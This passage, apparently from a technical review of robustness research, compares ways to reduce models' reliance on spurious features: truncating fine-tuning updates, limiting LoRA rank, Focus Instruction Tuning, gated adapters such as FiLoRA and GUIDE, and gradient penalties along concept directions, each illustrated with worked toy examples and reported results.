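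Sun and Troitskii tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP (identifying questions with the same meaning) and FEVER (checking claims against evidence). They measured how much more accurate the models were on majority groups than on minority groups. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation reduced this gap while lowering overall accuracy by less than 2 points. Sun and Troitskii report a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments in their abstract, but the reductions in their detailed results range from 23% to 68%, or about threefold at most.

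Keeping the smallest components made accuracy collapse faster than the group difference shrank, and keeping random components gave intermediate results. Sun and Troitskii conclude that the shortcut is in the "tail", the components with smaller singular values.

Another possibility is that truncation mostly moves the model back towards its original state. The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the components, but capturing 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values) took 73% to 78% of them, so the best truncations discarded much of what fine-tuning had changed. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate selective removal from partial reversion on each dataset. Shrinking the whole update to the same energy would be a useful control.

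In the paper's extra test on IMDB, a marker appeared in every negative training review and in no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on balanced data, and truncation raised this to 87%. Reversion to the original model's behavior clearly explains this gain. The original model already scored 88%, so skipping the fine-tuning would have worked slightly better.

Computing the truncated weights requires no group labels, but Sun and Troitskii needed them to choose k, because they picked the level that most reduced the measured difference between groups.

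### Limiting rank during training and afterwards

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a low rank helps because they limit rank at different stages. LoRA has to fit the training data within a low rank from the start, so it will learn a shortcut that lowers the loss quickly. Truncation starts from a model trained without that limit and removes the components that changed the weights least.

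Sun and Troitskii compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on CivilComments. At ranks 16 to 256, LoRA never matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning while also having a clearly smaller group difference. Some low-rank adapters had a smaller difference, but only because they had learned the task less well. This fits the token study, where rank 1 sometimes looked robust after too little training.

Their theories of where a shortcut lies are harder to reconcile. Mateos Salles expects it to occupy a few directions that even a small adapter can capture, while Sun and Troitskii expect it in the tail. Neither measured the directions, and both could be right about their own data, since a block of inserted dates is a much stronger and more uniform signal than the mention of an identity group in a comment.

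Other work suggests that the tail does not consist mainly of shortcuts. *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) found that adapters with large tail singular values generalised better than LoRA when the test data differed from the training data. *KiRA* (2026) estimated that full fine-tuning used about 118 directions on vision tasks and 340 on language tasks, far more than a rank-8 adapter has.

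A small adapter may fail to learn some unusual examples. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on examples that human annotators disagreed about rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. Examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer are a different kind of unusual example, but an adapter that fails to learn them will have the same low worst-group accuracy as one that has learned the shortcut.

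### Frozen layers, training length and learning rate

Freezing the encoder is a stricter limit than a low rank, and the evidence that it reduces reliance is somewhat better. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared retraining different amounts of a network on balanced data. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%. Starting from scratch also discarded the pretraining, so the gap can't all be attributed to freezing. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained language models to predict people's susceptibility to misinformation. Removing a shortcut changed up to 11% of answers after full fine-tuning and almost none when only the final layer had been trained.

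Mateos Salles tested CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-10, giving each of the ten classes its own coloured patch. When every training image carried its class's patch, freezing the encoder reduced reliance on the patches, which raised test accuracy by 77 to 89 points with LoRA but by 17 points with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. When three quarters of the training images carried the patch, freezing didn't help, and the gains were 3 to 4 points with LoRA and 4.4 with the frozen encoder. LoRA rank made no consistent difference in either case.

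Training the encoder on the task usually improves its features, but *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that training on Waterbirds could make them less useful when the core feature was a noisy predictor of the label.

Whether longer training reduces or increases reliance on a shortcut depends on how reliable the shortcut is in the training data. Longer training reduced the gap in the token study, where half of the affected class had no token and the model eventually had to learn from the text. It increased reliance in the texture experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, where the shortcut stayed reliable.

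Long training can also hurt when the classes are reweighted. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the classes by sampling the smaller class more often or giving it more weight. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA and CivilComments rose at first and then collapsed, probably because the network memorised the few minority examples it saw repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent this. Discarding data from the larger class avoided the repetition but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it would cut the number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

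A larger learning rate may reduce reliance on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found this effect across several image datasets and architectures, including a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. They suggest that the network follows the shortcut early in training, and a large learning rate makes its output scores grow quickly. The network then makes confident errors on examples where the shortcut fails, and these examples dominate the gradient.

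The earlier logistic regression shows how strong this effect can be. If 5% of examples are exceptions and the model follows the shortcut with a score of size 1, the exceptions account for 13% of the total of q, each example's weight in the gradient. At a score of size 5, they account for 89%. Under perfect confounding there are no exceptions, so a higher learning rate can't help in this way. Most of these networks were also trained from scratch, and none used LoRA. With LoRA, too high a learning rate could damage what the model learned in pretraining.

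None of this is a good reason to choose a particular rank for robustness. A sensible first step is to freeze the encoder and train a new readout, moving to LoRA or full fine-tuning only if accuracy on the exceptions is too low. When comparing ranks, each one needs its own learning rate and enough steps to learn the task, or the comparison will mostly measure undertraining. The main test for every candidate is to add the suspected token or background to examples of the opposite class and count how many answers change. The same test can be run on truncated versions of an existing fully fine-tuned model, with the original model as a baseline.

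## Instructing a model which features to use

Retraining a readout or truncating an update changes which features a model relies on for all its users. This is a problem when a feature is spurious for one task and core for another, as the background is for classifying birds and classifying habitats. Some methods therefore train a model to follow written instructions about which features to use, so that the user can choose for each input. Users can also put such instructions in an ordinary model's prompt, so the extra training is worthwhile only if it works better than prompting.

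### Focus Instruction Tuning

Lamb and colleagues built their test sets with controlled predictivity to evaluate *Focus Instruction Tuning* (FIT), presented at ICML 2025. FIT fine-tunes a language model on prompts that contain a *focus instruction*, which names a feature to focus on, a feature to ignore, or both. In 5% of cases the focus instruction is empty, so that the model also learns to do the task without one.

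The right answer depends on the instruction. Suppose that an example has the true label y and a spurious feature with value s, and that y_s is the label associated with s. The *focus label* y_focus is

- y, if the focus instruction is empty, names the core feature as the one to use, or only names a spurious feature to ignore;
- y_s, if it names the spurious feature as the one to use.

Training minimises the average of

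−log p(y_focus | I, I_focus, x),

where x is the input, I the ordinary task instruction and I_focus the focus instruction. This is the usual fine-tuning loss with the focus label in place of the true one. Lamb and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 16.

*Focus accuracy* is the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the focus label. When a model is instructed to use a spurious feature, high focus accuracy means that it gives wrong answers where the feature is misleading.

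The conference slides by Lamb and colleagues include an example based on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In a park, an old man helps a much younger man remember the details of a party. The question is who has trouble remembering things, and the options are the younger man, the old man and "cannot answer". The story implies that it is the younger man, although the old man fits a stereotype about age.

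| Focus instruction | Focus label |
|---|---|
| None | The younger man |
| Focus on the context | The younger man |
| Ignore age | The younger man |
| Focus on the context, ignore age | The younger man |
| Focus on age | The old man |
| Focus on age, ignore the context | The old man |

Only examples where y and y_s differ can show whether the model follows instructions. If the old man had been the forgetful one, all six labels would be "the old man", and the model could match them all while ignoring the instructions.

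The slides also list an instruction that only rules out using the context. The formal definition gives it no focus label, which is reasonable because a story may involve both age and gender, and the instruction does not specify which to use.

### Results on language inference

For the MNLI experiment, Lamb and colleagues paired government texts with the label "contradiction", fiction with "neutral" and travel writing with "entailment". Genre did not predict the true label in training, so the model could learn these pairings only from the focus labels. The table shows focus accuracy averaged over the four test sets. "Prompting" means giving the original model the same instructions.

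| Model | Method | Use the logical relation | Ignore genre | Use genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Prompting | 71.1% | 71.6% | 36.2% |
| | Fine-tuning on true labels | 87.5% | 88.5% | 33.4% |
| | FIT | 87.5% | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 68.8% | 68.2% | 37.0% |
| | Fine-tuning on true labels | 88.0% | 87.9% | 35.2% |
| | FIT | 86.5% | 86.5% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | Prompting | 59.8% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
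| | Fine-tuning on true labels | 89.0% | 89.1% | 33.7% |
| | FIT | 80.7% | 78.1% | 89.4% |

A model that always gave the true label would score about 35% in the last column, because the genre's label matches the true label that often across the four test sets. The models fine-tuned on true labels score almost exactly this, so they ignore the instruction. FIT's models score 89% to 96%, which is clear evidence that they follow the instruction.

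FIT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the models were told to use the logical relation or ignore genre, and with Vicuna it did 8 to 11 points worse. In this experiment, FIT taught the models to use genre on request but did not make them better at ignoring it. Ordinary fine-tuning did well because the training data contained no shortcut to learn.

Lamb and colleagues also trained models on the focus labels without the focus instructions. These models scored only 50% to 55% on using genre and 58% to 76% on using the logical relation. FIT's results therefore depend on the instructions as well as the unusual labels.

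On three genres absent from training, FIT's focus accuracy stayed above 80% when the instruction was to use the logical relation or ignore genre, but it was low when the instruction was to use genre. This is expected, because the researchers had paired the new genres with labels arbitrarily, and the models could not have learned, for example, that face-to-face conversations go with contradiction. The models still changed their answers when the instruction changed.

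This failure also shows that the models had learned to follow an instruction to use genre in this dataset by looking up one of three memorised pairings. A model could do this without any general ability to raise or lower its reliance on a feature.

### Results on social stereotypes

BBQ is a better test of generalisation, because a model can know from pretraining which answer a stereotype suggests. Lamb and colleagues trained on six social features, such as gender and race, and held out three others. On the held-out features, FIT's focus accuracy was 97% to 98% when the model was told to ignore the feature and 83% to 85% when it was told to use the feature. The next table gives the results for the six trained features.

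| Model | Prompting, no focus instruction | Prompting, ignore the feature | Prompting, use the feature | FIT, ignore the feature | FIT, use the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 79.0% | 33.8% | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 50.8% | 53.3% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 44.4% | 47.9% | 37.1% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels again did about as well as FIT at ignoring the feature, scoring 97% to 100%. So did a debiasing method that trains the main model together with a second one that has learned only the stereotyped answers. Unlike FIT, neither method lets the user tell the model to use the stereotype again, but someone who only ever wants the model to ignore stereotypes has little reason to choose FIT.

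A similar experiment with HANS went less well. Lamb and colleagues trained Llama on two of the word-overlap rules and tested it on the third, that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. Focus accuracy was high for the trained rules but lower for the new one. They suggest the model did worse because the rules overlap. For example, "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" paired with "The actor slept" fits all three. The experiment paired one trained rule with entailment and the other with contradiction, so such an example has no single spurious label. As with the new genres, the model also had no way to infer which label went with the new rule.

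### How far plain prompting gets

In the BBQ table, telling a model to ignore a social feature changed its accuracy by −2.6 to +3.5 points. Adding four solved examples to the prompt helped Vicuna, whose accuracy rose from 45.4% without a focus instruction to 54.7% with one. It made almost no difference for the other two models. On MNLI, telling a model to ignore genre changed accuracy by −2.6 to +0.3 points compared with no focus instruction.

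These comparisons within one model are more informative than the gap between prompting and FIT, because FIT also trains the model on the task. The prompting scores may also be low for reasons unrelated to instructions. On film reviews with two equally common labels, the original Llama scored 50.0% both with no focus instruction and with every instruction that told it to use the sentiment. It probably gave the same answer every time, which looks more like a problem with the prompt or the answer format than an inability to recognise sentiment.

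All three models are also old and small by current standards. Newer ones may follow such instructions better, and testing this requires no training.

### Skewed training data and general ability

FIT's synthetic training sets have the spurious correlation removed because, as Lamb and colleagues explain, a model could otherwise use genre to predict the true label even when instructed to use the logical relation. But people usually want such a method because their data are skewed, and skewed data give FIT less to learn from. If the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction ρ of training examples, the two possible focus labels differ in only 1 − ρ of them, which is two thirds of the examples at ρ = 1/3 and 5% at ρ = 0.95. Under perfect confounding, every instruction gives an example the same focus label, so a model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring the instructions.

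Lamb and colleagues reply that exact independence isn't necessary, because FIT works on BBQ, which they did not rebalance. But their results suggest that BBQ is an easy case. Models that answered almost every question correctly gave the stereotyped answer only about 25% of the time, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. If the training questions are similar, the stereotype was never a useful shortcut. The BBQ result shows that some departure from independence does no harm, but it is weak evidence that FIT would work on a feature that predicts the correct answer 95% of the time.

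FIT also requires each training example to be annotated with its spurious feature and the label that goes with it. Lamb and colleagues argue that developers should be looking for such features anyway, that automated methods could supply the annotations, and that users can name new features after training. The results on held-out stereotypes support the last point, at least for features the model can already recognize.

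The checks on general ability found little damage. GPT-4o rated answers to 500 general prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.51 to 3.45 for Llama, stayed at 3.65 for Mistral and rose from 3.46 to 3.50 for Vicuna, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6% for Llama and from 29.4% to 29.0% for Mistral. Both models started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this test could have detected little damage.

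Rewording the focus instructions barely changed focus accuracy. FIT also worked on BBQ with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and on questions with free-form answers.

### Adapters with gates

FIT leaves open how an instruction acts inside the model. FiLoRA (Focus-and-Ignore LoRA), which Chung and colleagues released in February 2026 and have since revised, adds explicit controls. It divides a LoRA adapter into groups, each meant for one kind of feature, and multiplies each group by a *gate* between 0 and 1:

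W′ = W + Σ_g g_g(I) ΔW_g, where ΔW_g = B_g A_gᵀ.

As in ordinary LoRA, W stays frozen. A small network h takes only the instruction I as input, and the gates are g(I) = σ(h(I)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Every layer uses the same gates.

Training uses the true label when the instruction favours core features and a *proxy label* when it favours spurious ones. The proxy label is another model's answer to the same question, obtained by prompting that model to use only restricted cues. For film genres, these cues include the poster's colours, lettering and layout. The loss for each example is

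cross-entropy + λ Σ_g α_g g_g(I),

where α_g is −1 for a group that the instruction should open, +1 for one it should close, and 0 otherwise. Chung and colleagues keep λ small so that this gate penalty doesn't dominate the task.

They argue that this is not multi-task learning, since the set of labels never changes and the model never receives a marker for which kind of label applies. But the instruction itself indicates which kind applies. An instruction to rely on the poster's appearance is paired with the proxy label, so the model can learn to switch between two sets of answers, much as it does in FIT.

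### A worked example with two gates

The toy bird classifier can be used to see what the gates do. As before, z₁ describes the bird and z₂ the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose that the frozen model's score is z₁ + 0.5z₂, the bird group adds 2z₁ and the background group adds 2z₂. With gates g₁ and g₂, the score is

s = (1 + 2g₁)z₁ + (0.5 + 2g₂)z₂.

If h(I) = (2.2, −2.2) for the instruction to focus on the bird, the gates are 0.9 and 0.1. With α = (−1, +1), the gate penalty is λ(−0.9 + 0.1) = −0.8λ. It would be 0 if both gates were 0.5.

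The table is for a waterbird on land, where z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. Its last column gives the absolute value of the derivative of log p with respect to each gate, where p = σ(s) is the probability of "waterbird".

| Instruction | Gates (bird, background) | Score formula | Score | Change in score if the background becomes water | Sensitivity to each gate (bird, background) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the bird | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8z₁ + 0.7z₂ | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.22, 0.22 |
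| Neutral | 0.5, 0.5 | 2z₁ + 1.5z₂ | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Focus on the background | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.2z₁ + 2.3z₂ | −1.1 | 4.6 | 1.50, 1.50 |
| Both gates closed | 0, 0 | z₁ + 0.5z₂ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.76, 0.76 |

The instruction works in this example, because the model classifies the bird correctly when the focus is on the bird and wrongly when it is on the background. But the last two columns measure different things. The effect of changing the background more than triples between the first row and the third, while the model is equally sensitive to the two gates in every row. The derivative with respect to a gate depends on how much the group would add if the gate opened further, which can be large even when the gate is closed.

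### What Chung and colleagues measured

Chung and colleagues tested FiLoRA on film genres (MM-IMDb) and two sets of acted emotional clips (CREMA-D and RAVDESS). They measured how much a feature group's gate changes between an instruction to focus on those features and one to ignore them. The average change, |g_g(focus) − g_g(ignore)|, is called the *gate modulation range*. It was 0.35 to 0.42 for core groups and 0.39 to 0.47 for spurious ones. The gates do respond to instructions, but the gate penalty trains them to do so, so the result mainly confirms that training worked.

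Their *reliance sensitivity* is the size of the derivative in the last column of the toy table, |∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g_g|, averaged over groups.

| | Told to focus on core features | Neutral instruction | Told to ignore core features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to core gates | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| Sensitivity to spurious gates | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Ratio of core to spurious | 2.59 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

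The ratio changes a lot, which the linear toy example can't explain, so the instruction must alter how the gates interact with the rest of the network. The ratio still doesn't measure how much the output depends on the plot or the poster, since nobody changed either of them.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Under neutral instructions, the spurious sensitivities reported separately for the three datasets are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.12, and no average of these can be as low as 0.098. The tables have no error bars, so readers can't tell how much the numbers vary between training runs.

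Chung and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the adapter into groups. The ratio of core to spurious sensitivity was 2.47 with groups based on meaning, 1.53 with coarser groups and 1.08 with random ones. This is some evidence that the groups differ in function as well as name, although it relies on the same derivative.

They also used FiLoRA to caption photographs from Flickr30K. Across seven instructions, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, stayed between 109.7 and 113.5. With an instruction to focus on appearance, one caption mentioned a girl's bright blue shirt and the red wheels of her skates. With an instruction to avoid appearance, the captions used "a person" for the girl and, in another photograph, "an animal" for a bird.

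These captions show control over what the model mentions, but not necessarily over which features it uses. A model may need a bird's appearance to recognise that the image contains an animal at all, even if the caption doesn't describe that appearance.

### Do the gates control the named features?

Because W is frozen, the model keeps whatever reliance it had before. In the toy example, closing both gates still leaves a background weight of 0.5. An adapter could learn to cancel that weight, for instance with a background group that adds −0.5z₂, but this group would have to be open to suppress the background, and closing it would bring the reliance back. Chung and colleagues present the freezing as an advantage because it ensures that any change in behaviour comes from the adapter and its gates.

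The formula also doesn't tie a group to the feature it is named after. Placing an adapter in the layers that process images could restrict it to visual information, but wouldn't separate a poster's colours from its faces. Any closer match between a group and its feature has to come from training, through the proxy labels and the gate penalty. Chung and colleagues offer the grouping comparison as evidence that meaningful groups help, and acknowledge that how best to choose them is an open question.

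The proxy labels are uncertain, because a model prompted to look only at a poster's colours may still recognise the film. The proxy labels agreed with the true labels in 68% of cases for MM-IMDb, 61% for CREMA-D and 59% for RAVDESS. Chung and colleagues describe the proxy labels as leaning towards the spurious features, not as purely spurious. They restricted the labelling model's inputs to limit leaks, and evaluated FiLoRA only against the true labels. They also note that the moderate agreement rules out simple copying of the true labels. But the labelling model may still have used some core features, and the agreement rates can't show which cues it used.

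The most direct evidence comes from removing spurious features from the inputs. When Chung and colleagues did this, FiLoRA kept more of its original predictions than full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA or prompting alone. Its accuracy also declined more slowly as they suppressed more of those features. The accuracy result matters because a model that always gave the same answer would keep all its original predictions. But this experiment compares different methods, whereas the best test of an instruction is to compare the same model under opposite instructions.

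### GUIDE

Han, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, ran that test. GUIDE comes from largely the same research group and keeps the gated adapters, but its gates also depend on the model's current internal state, so they can change from word to word. Its reliance sensitivity is now

RS_c(I) = average of |log p(y | x, I) − log p(y | Δ_c(x), I)|,

where Δ_c(x) is the input after an edit aimed at one kind of evidence, c. The edits include changing colours, replacing backgrounds and masking objects. This meets the objection to the gate derivative. Comparing RS_c under two instructions also reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the edit is the same in both cases.

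Han and colleagues used GQA, a set of questions about photographs, to compare an instruction to focus on actions and interactions with one to focus on appearance. The model gave the same answer under both in 93.8% of cases, but its reliance sensitivity changed by an average of 0.19. This is a difference in log-probabilities, so an edit's effect on the answer's probability changed by a factor of about 1.2. Predictions were also more stable to colour changes when the model was told to focus on interactions. Removing objects made predictions much less stable under every instruction.

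Oddly, answers were more consistent between two opposite instructions than between a neutral instruction and a specific one. On GQA, switching from a neutral instruction to one about actions and interactions changed reliance by only 0.09, but the answers stayed the same in just 89.7% of cases. The pattern was the same on the other five datasets, and Han and colleagues don't explain it.

It is also unclear how the gates learn what the instructions mean. GUIDE drops the proxy labels and trains on the true answer regardless of the instruction. The only other term in its loss pushes gates toward 0 or 1. Swapping the appearance and background groups, along with their gates, would leave the model's outputs and loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which group should handle appearance. Han and colleagues mention rough methods for locating evidence and assigning it to groups, but the loss doesn't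 use them. They warn against treating a group's activity as a sign that a single concept is present, and acknowledge that an edit may affect several kinds of evidence at once.

They also tested prompting alone, with much more recent models than those used for FIT:

| Method on GQA | Change in reliance sensitivity | Stability under edits |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Gates that don't respond to the instruction | 0.10 | 0.86 |
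| One adapter group with a single gate | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompting alone | 0.06 | 0.79 |

Prompting alone changed reliance about a third as much as GUIDE did. The results on the other five datasets were similar. The exact set-up of the prompting baseline is uncertain because the paper reports a gate modulation score of 0.18 for it, and a model controlled only by its prompt should have no gates to measure.

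Anyone considering these methods can compare them on their own task using matched pairs, such as images of the same bird on different backgrounds. An effective instruction to ignore the background should lower the share of birds whose predicted label changes with the background, without lowering accuracy. If adding the instruction to the prompt already does this, training an adapter is unnecessary.

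## Penalising reliance on a named feature during training

Prompts and gated adapters let a user steer a model one input at a time. A developer who knows that the background should never decide the label can instead add a training penalty that grows with the model's reliance on the background. This penalty can work even under perfect confounding, because it doesn't need training examples in which the shortcut fails.

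### Penalising explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the parts of each input that should not matter and penalise the model for being sensitive to them. Apart from an ordinary penalty on large weights, their loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)²,

where A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes, the derivative is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the logit. Penalising the derivative of the probability p itself would be weaker, because that is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit. At p = 0.99, this factor is 0.01, while the size of the other is 0.98.

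One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. Penalising reliance on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

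Another of their datasets was perfectly confounded, because either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, fitted every image. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising sensitivity to the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required about 1,000 marked images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

Ordinary validation data can't be used to choose the penalty weight λ, because they contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the model to guessing.

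A pixel mask can isolate a square in a corner, but not a colour cast that covers the same pixels as a tumour. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) instead penalises gradients with respect to the network's internal activations, along a direction that represents the feature. It computes the direction as Σ(a(x) − ā)(t − t̄), where a(x) is the activation for input x, t is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and bars denote averages. This direction is a multiple of the difference of means (DoM). RR-ClArC, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender compared, uses the same kind of penalty.

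### The penalty along an internal direction

Fel and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, gave this idea a general form. Training minimises

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ E[ν(z, v)²],

where R is the ordinary task loss, z the representation at a chosen layer, and v the concept direction, with length 1. The term ν measures how the readout's score responds along v. It can be any of the four measures used earlier to test reliance, which were deletion, swaps, noise and the gradient. Another option is *Gradient × Input*, ⟨∇s(z), v⟩⟨z, v⟩, which multiplies the gradient along v by the amount of the feature present.

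Using the score rather than the loss in ν matters because, for squared error, the gradient of the loss along v is (s − y)⟨w, v⟩. This is zero on the training data for any model that fits that data exactly, even one that uses only the background.

For a linear readout on fixed activations, Fel and colleagues prove that the penalty does not raise the task loss when the task can be solved equally well without the feature. If some readout with ⟨w, v⟩ = 0 achieves the lowest possible task loss, then for every λ > 0 the penalised solutions are exactly the readouts that achieve this loss and satisfy ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.

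The toy bird classifier illustrates this under perfect confounding. The training birds lie at (1, 1), with label 1, and at (−1, −1), with label −1. The readout is s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and the loss is squared error. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the labels perfectly, so the penalty determines which of these weights training favours.

| Penalised direction | Weights (bird, background) | Score, waterbird on land | Change if the background becomes water |
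|---|---|---|---|
| None, training starts at zero | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the true background direction | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4, −3 | 7 | −6 |

In the last row, the model treats water as strong evidence against a waterbird. It would still classify every bird correctly, so worst-group accuracy (WGA) would not reveal the problem. A direction like (0.6, 0.8) could arise in practice, since it is close to the DoM of the skewed Waterbirds training set. With perfect confounding, that DoM would be (1, 1)/√2, and the penalty would work against the task.

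### The training loop

1. Choose a layer, and collect examples that show the feature both present and absent with everything else unchanged.
2. Pass them through the current network and compute v = δ/‖δ‖. For the birds, δ is the average of z on water minus z on land.
3. For each training batch, add λν(z, v)² to the task loss and update the weights.
4. After a fixed number of steps, recompute v on the updated network and continue.

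If the encoder is frozen, v never changes and step 4 is unnecessary. Penalising a gradient requires differentiating a derivative, which standard software does with a second backward pass. Noise, deletion and swaps need only another pass through the readout.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, on their perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, with 2,066 training birds. They estimated v from 128 images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without using the birds' class labels. The test set contained 256 other birds, each also shown on both backgrounds.

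Training the whole network by ERM gave a WGA of 51.6%. The next table gives the results with the penalties. Its last column shows how well, by AUC, the original background direction still separated water from land after training.

| Encoder | Where the penalty acts | WGA with penalties | AUC of the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, linear readout | Last layer | Above 95% | Unchanged |
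| Frozen, nonlinear readout | Last layer | Above 94% | Unchanged |
| Trained | Last layer | 93% to 97.7% | From near 1.0 to near chance |
| Trained | Block 9 | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1.0 |

This is strong evidence that a penalty can supply information missing from the labels, but the procedure still relies on some exceptions to the usual match between bird and background. Half of the 128 images and half of the validation images show a bird on the wrong background. Anyone who can make such pairs could also label the birds and retrain the readout on them, which would be a simpler repair to try first.

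With a frozen encoder, erasing the background by projection, LEACE or iterative nullspace projection (INLP) raised worst-group accuracy about as much as the penalties did. Unlike the penalties, erasure also meant that the original direction could no longer detect the background in the activations.

### Choosing the direction

With a frozen encoder, the choice of measure hardly mattered, but the choice of direction did. In a separate comparison using Gradient × Input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction v was a difference of means and about 80% when it was the weight vector of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images. Accuracy fell as Fel and colleagues turned v away from the difference of means.

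They explain the gap with a family of directions that maximise

R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R²(v) is the squared correlation between the feature and the activations along v, and V(v) is the variance of the activations along v. With γ = 0, only the correlation counts, and the result is a least-squares probe. With γ = 1, the result is the DoM. As γ grows further, the direction turns towards the one in which the activations vary most, whatever the cause.

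In the earlier two-entry example, the DoM was (1, 0) and the probe pointed along (1, −0.8). The probe has the higher correlation (R² of 0.41 against 0.20), but the activations vary much less along its direction (variance of 0.37 against 1.25). A penalty along the probe's direction therefore constrains a direction with little variation, and the readout can still use the larger change that the background causes.

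The results on Waterbirds fit this account. WGA was only 61% to 63% at γ = 0, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell beyond that. At γ = 1.5, the nonlinear readout did about 1.5 points better than the DoM, so the DoM is a good default but not always the best choice.

### When the encoder moves the background

A penalised direction that is right at the start can become wrong if the encoder is also training. Suppose the readout has learned to ignore z₂, the background entry, and the remaining errors still correlate with the background. The encoder can reduce these errors by adding some background to z₁, which the readout uses. If z₁ becomes the bird plus 0.3 times the background, the penalty along the original direction (0, 1) is still zero, even though the score depends on the background again.

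Fel and colleagues derive how fast this re-encoding happens in a two-layer linear network where a fixed projection removes the original direction. Just after the removal, the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to both the readout's weight on the remaining directions and the correlation between the errors and the removed feature. It grows along the direction the readout already uses for the core feature.

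The same movement occurred in DINOv2. With a fixed v, WGA rose at first while the actual background direction moved away from the penalised one. Recomputing v lets the penalty follow the background direction. In runs with an update every 50 steps, WGA was about 85% before the first update and about 95% afterwards. This compares two stages of the same runs, so it doesn't show what WGA a fixed direction would have reached. In runs with an update every 5,000 steps, reliance grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one.

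The right interval between updates depends on the learning rate, and updating more often isn't always safer. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly refitted a projection that erased the unwanted feature. With at least 20 steps between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature that overlapped with the core features, so the next refit damaged those too. Accuracy fell to about 50%, although 65.2% was possible without the unwanted feature. With at most 10 steps, linear probes found almost no trace of the feature, but accuracy stayed at 80% because the network had learned to use a nonlinear encoding of it. This was a single run, and it used erasure instead of a penalty, but it is a good reason to test a trained model with swapped backgrounds as well as a linear probe.

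### Ceasing to use a feature or ceasing to encode it

The penalties have different effects on a trainable encoder. In the toy readout s = z₁ + 2z₂, where z₂ encodes the background, the gradient with respect to z₂ is 2 and Gradient × Input is 2z₂. The model can lower both by reducing the weight of 2 until it stops using the background. It can also lower Gradient × Input alone by shrinking z₂ until the background is no longer encoded, which leaves the gradient at 2.

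Both outcomes occurred in DINOv2. Under the gradient penalty, the average representations of the four Waterbirds groups moved but stayed apart. Under Gradient × Input with v updated regularly, the average representations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class, and even a newly trained nonlinear probe could not detect the background.

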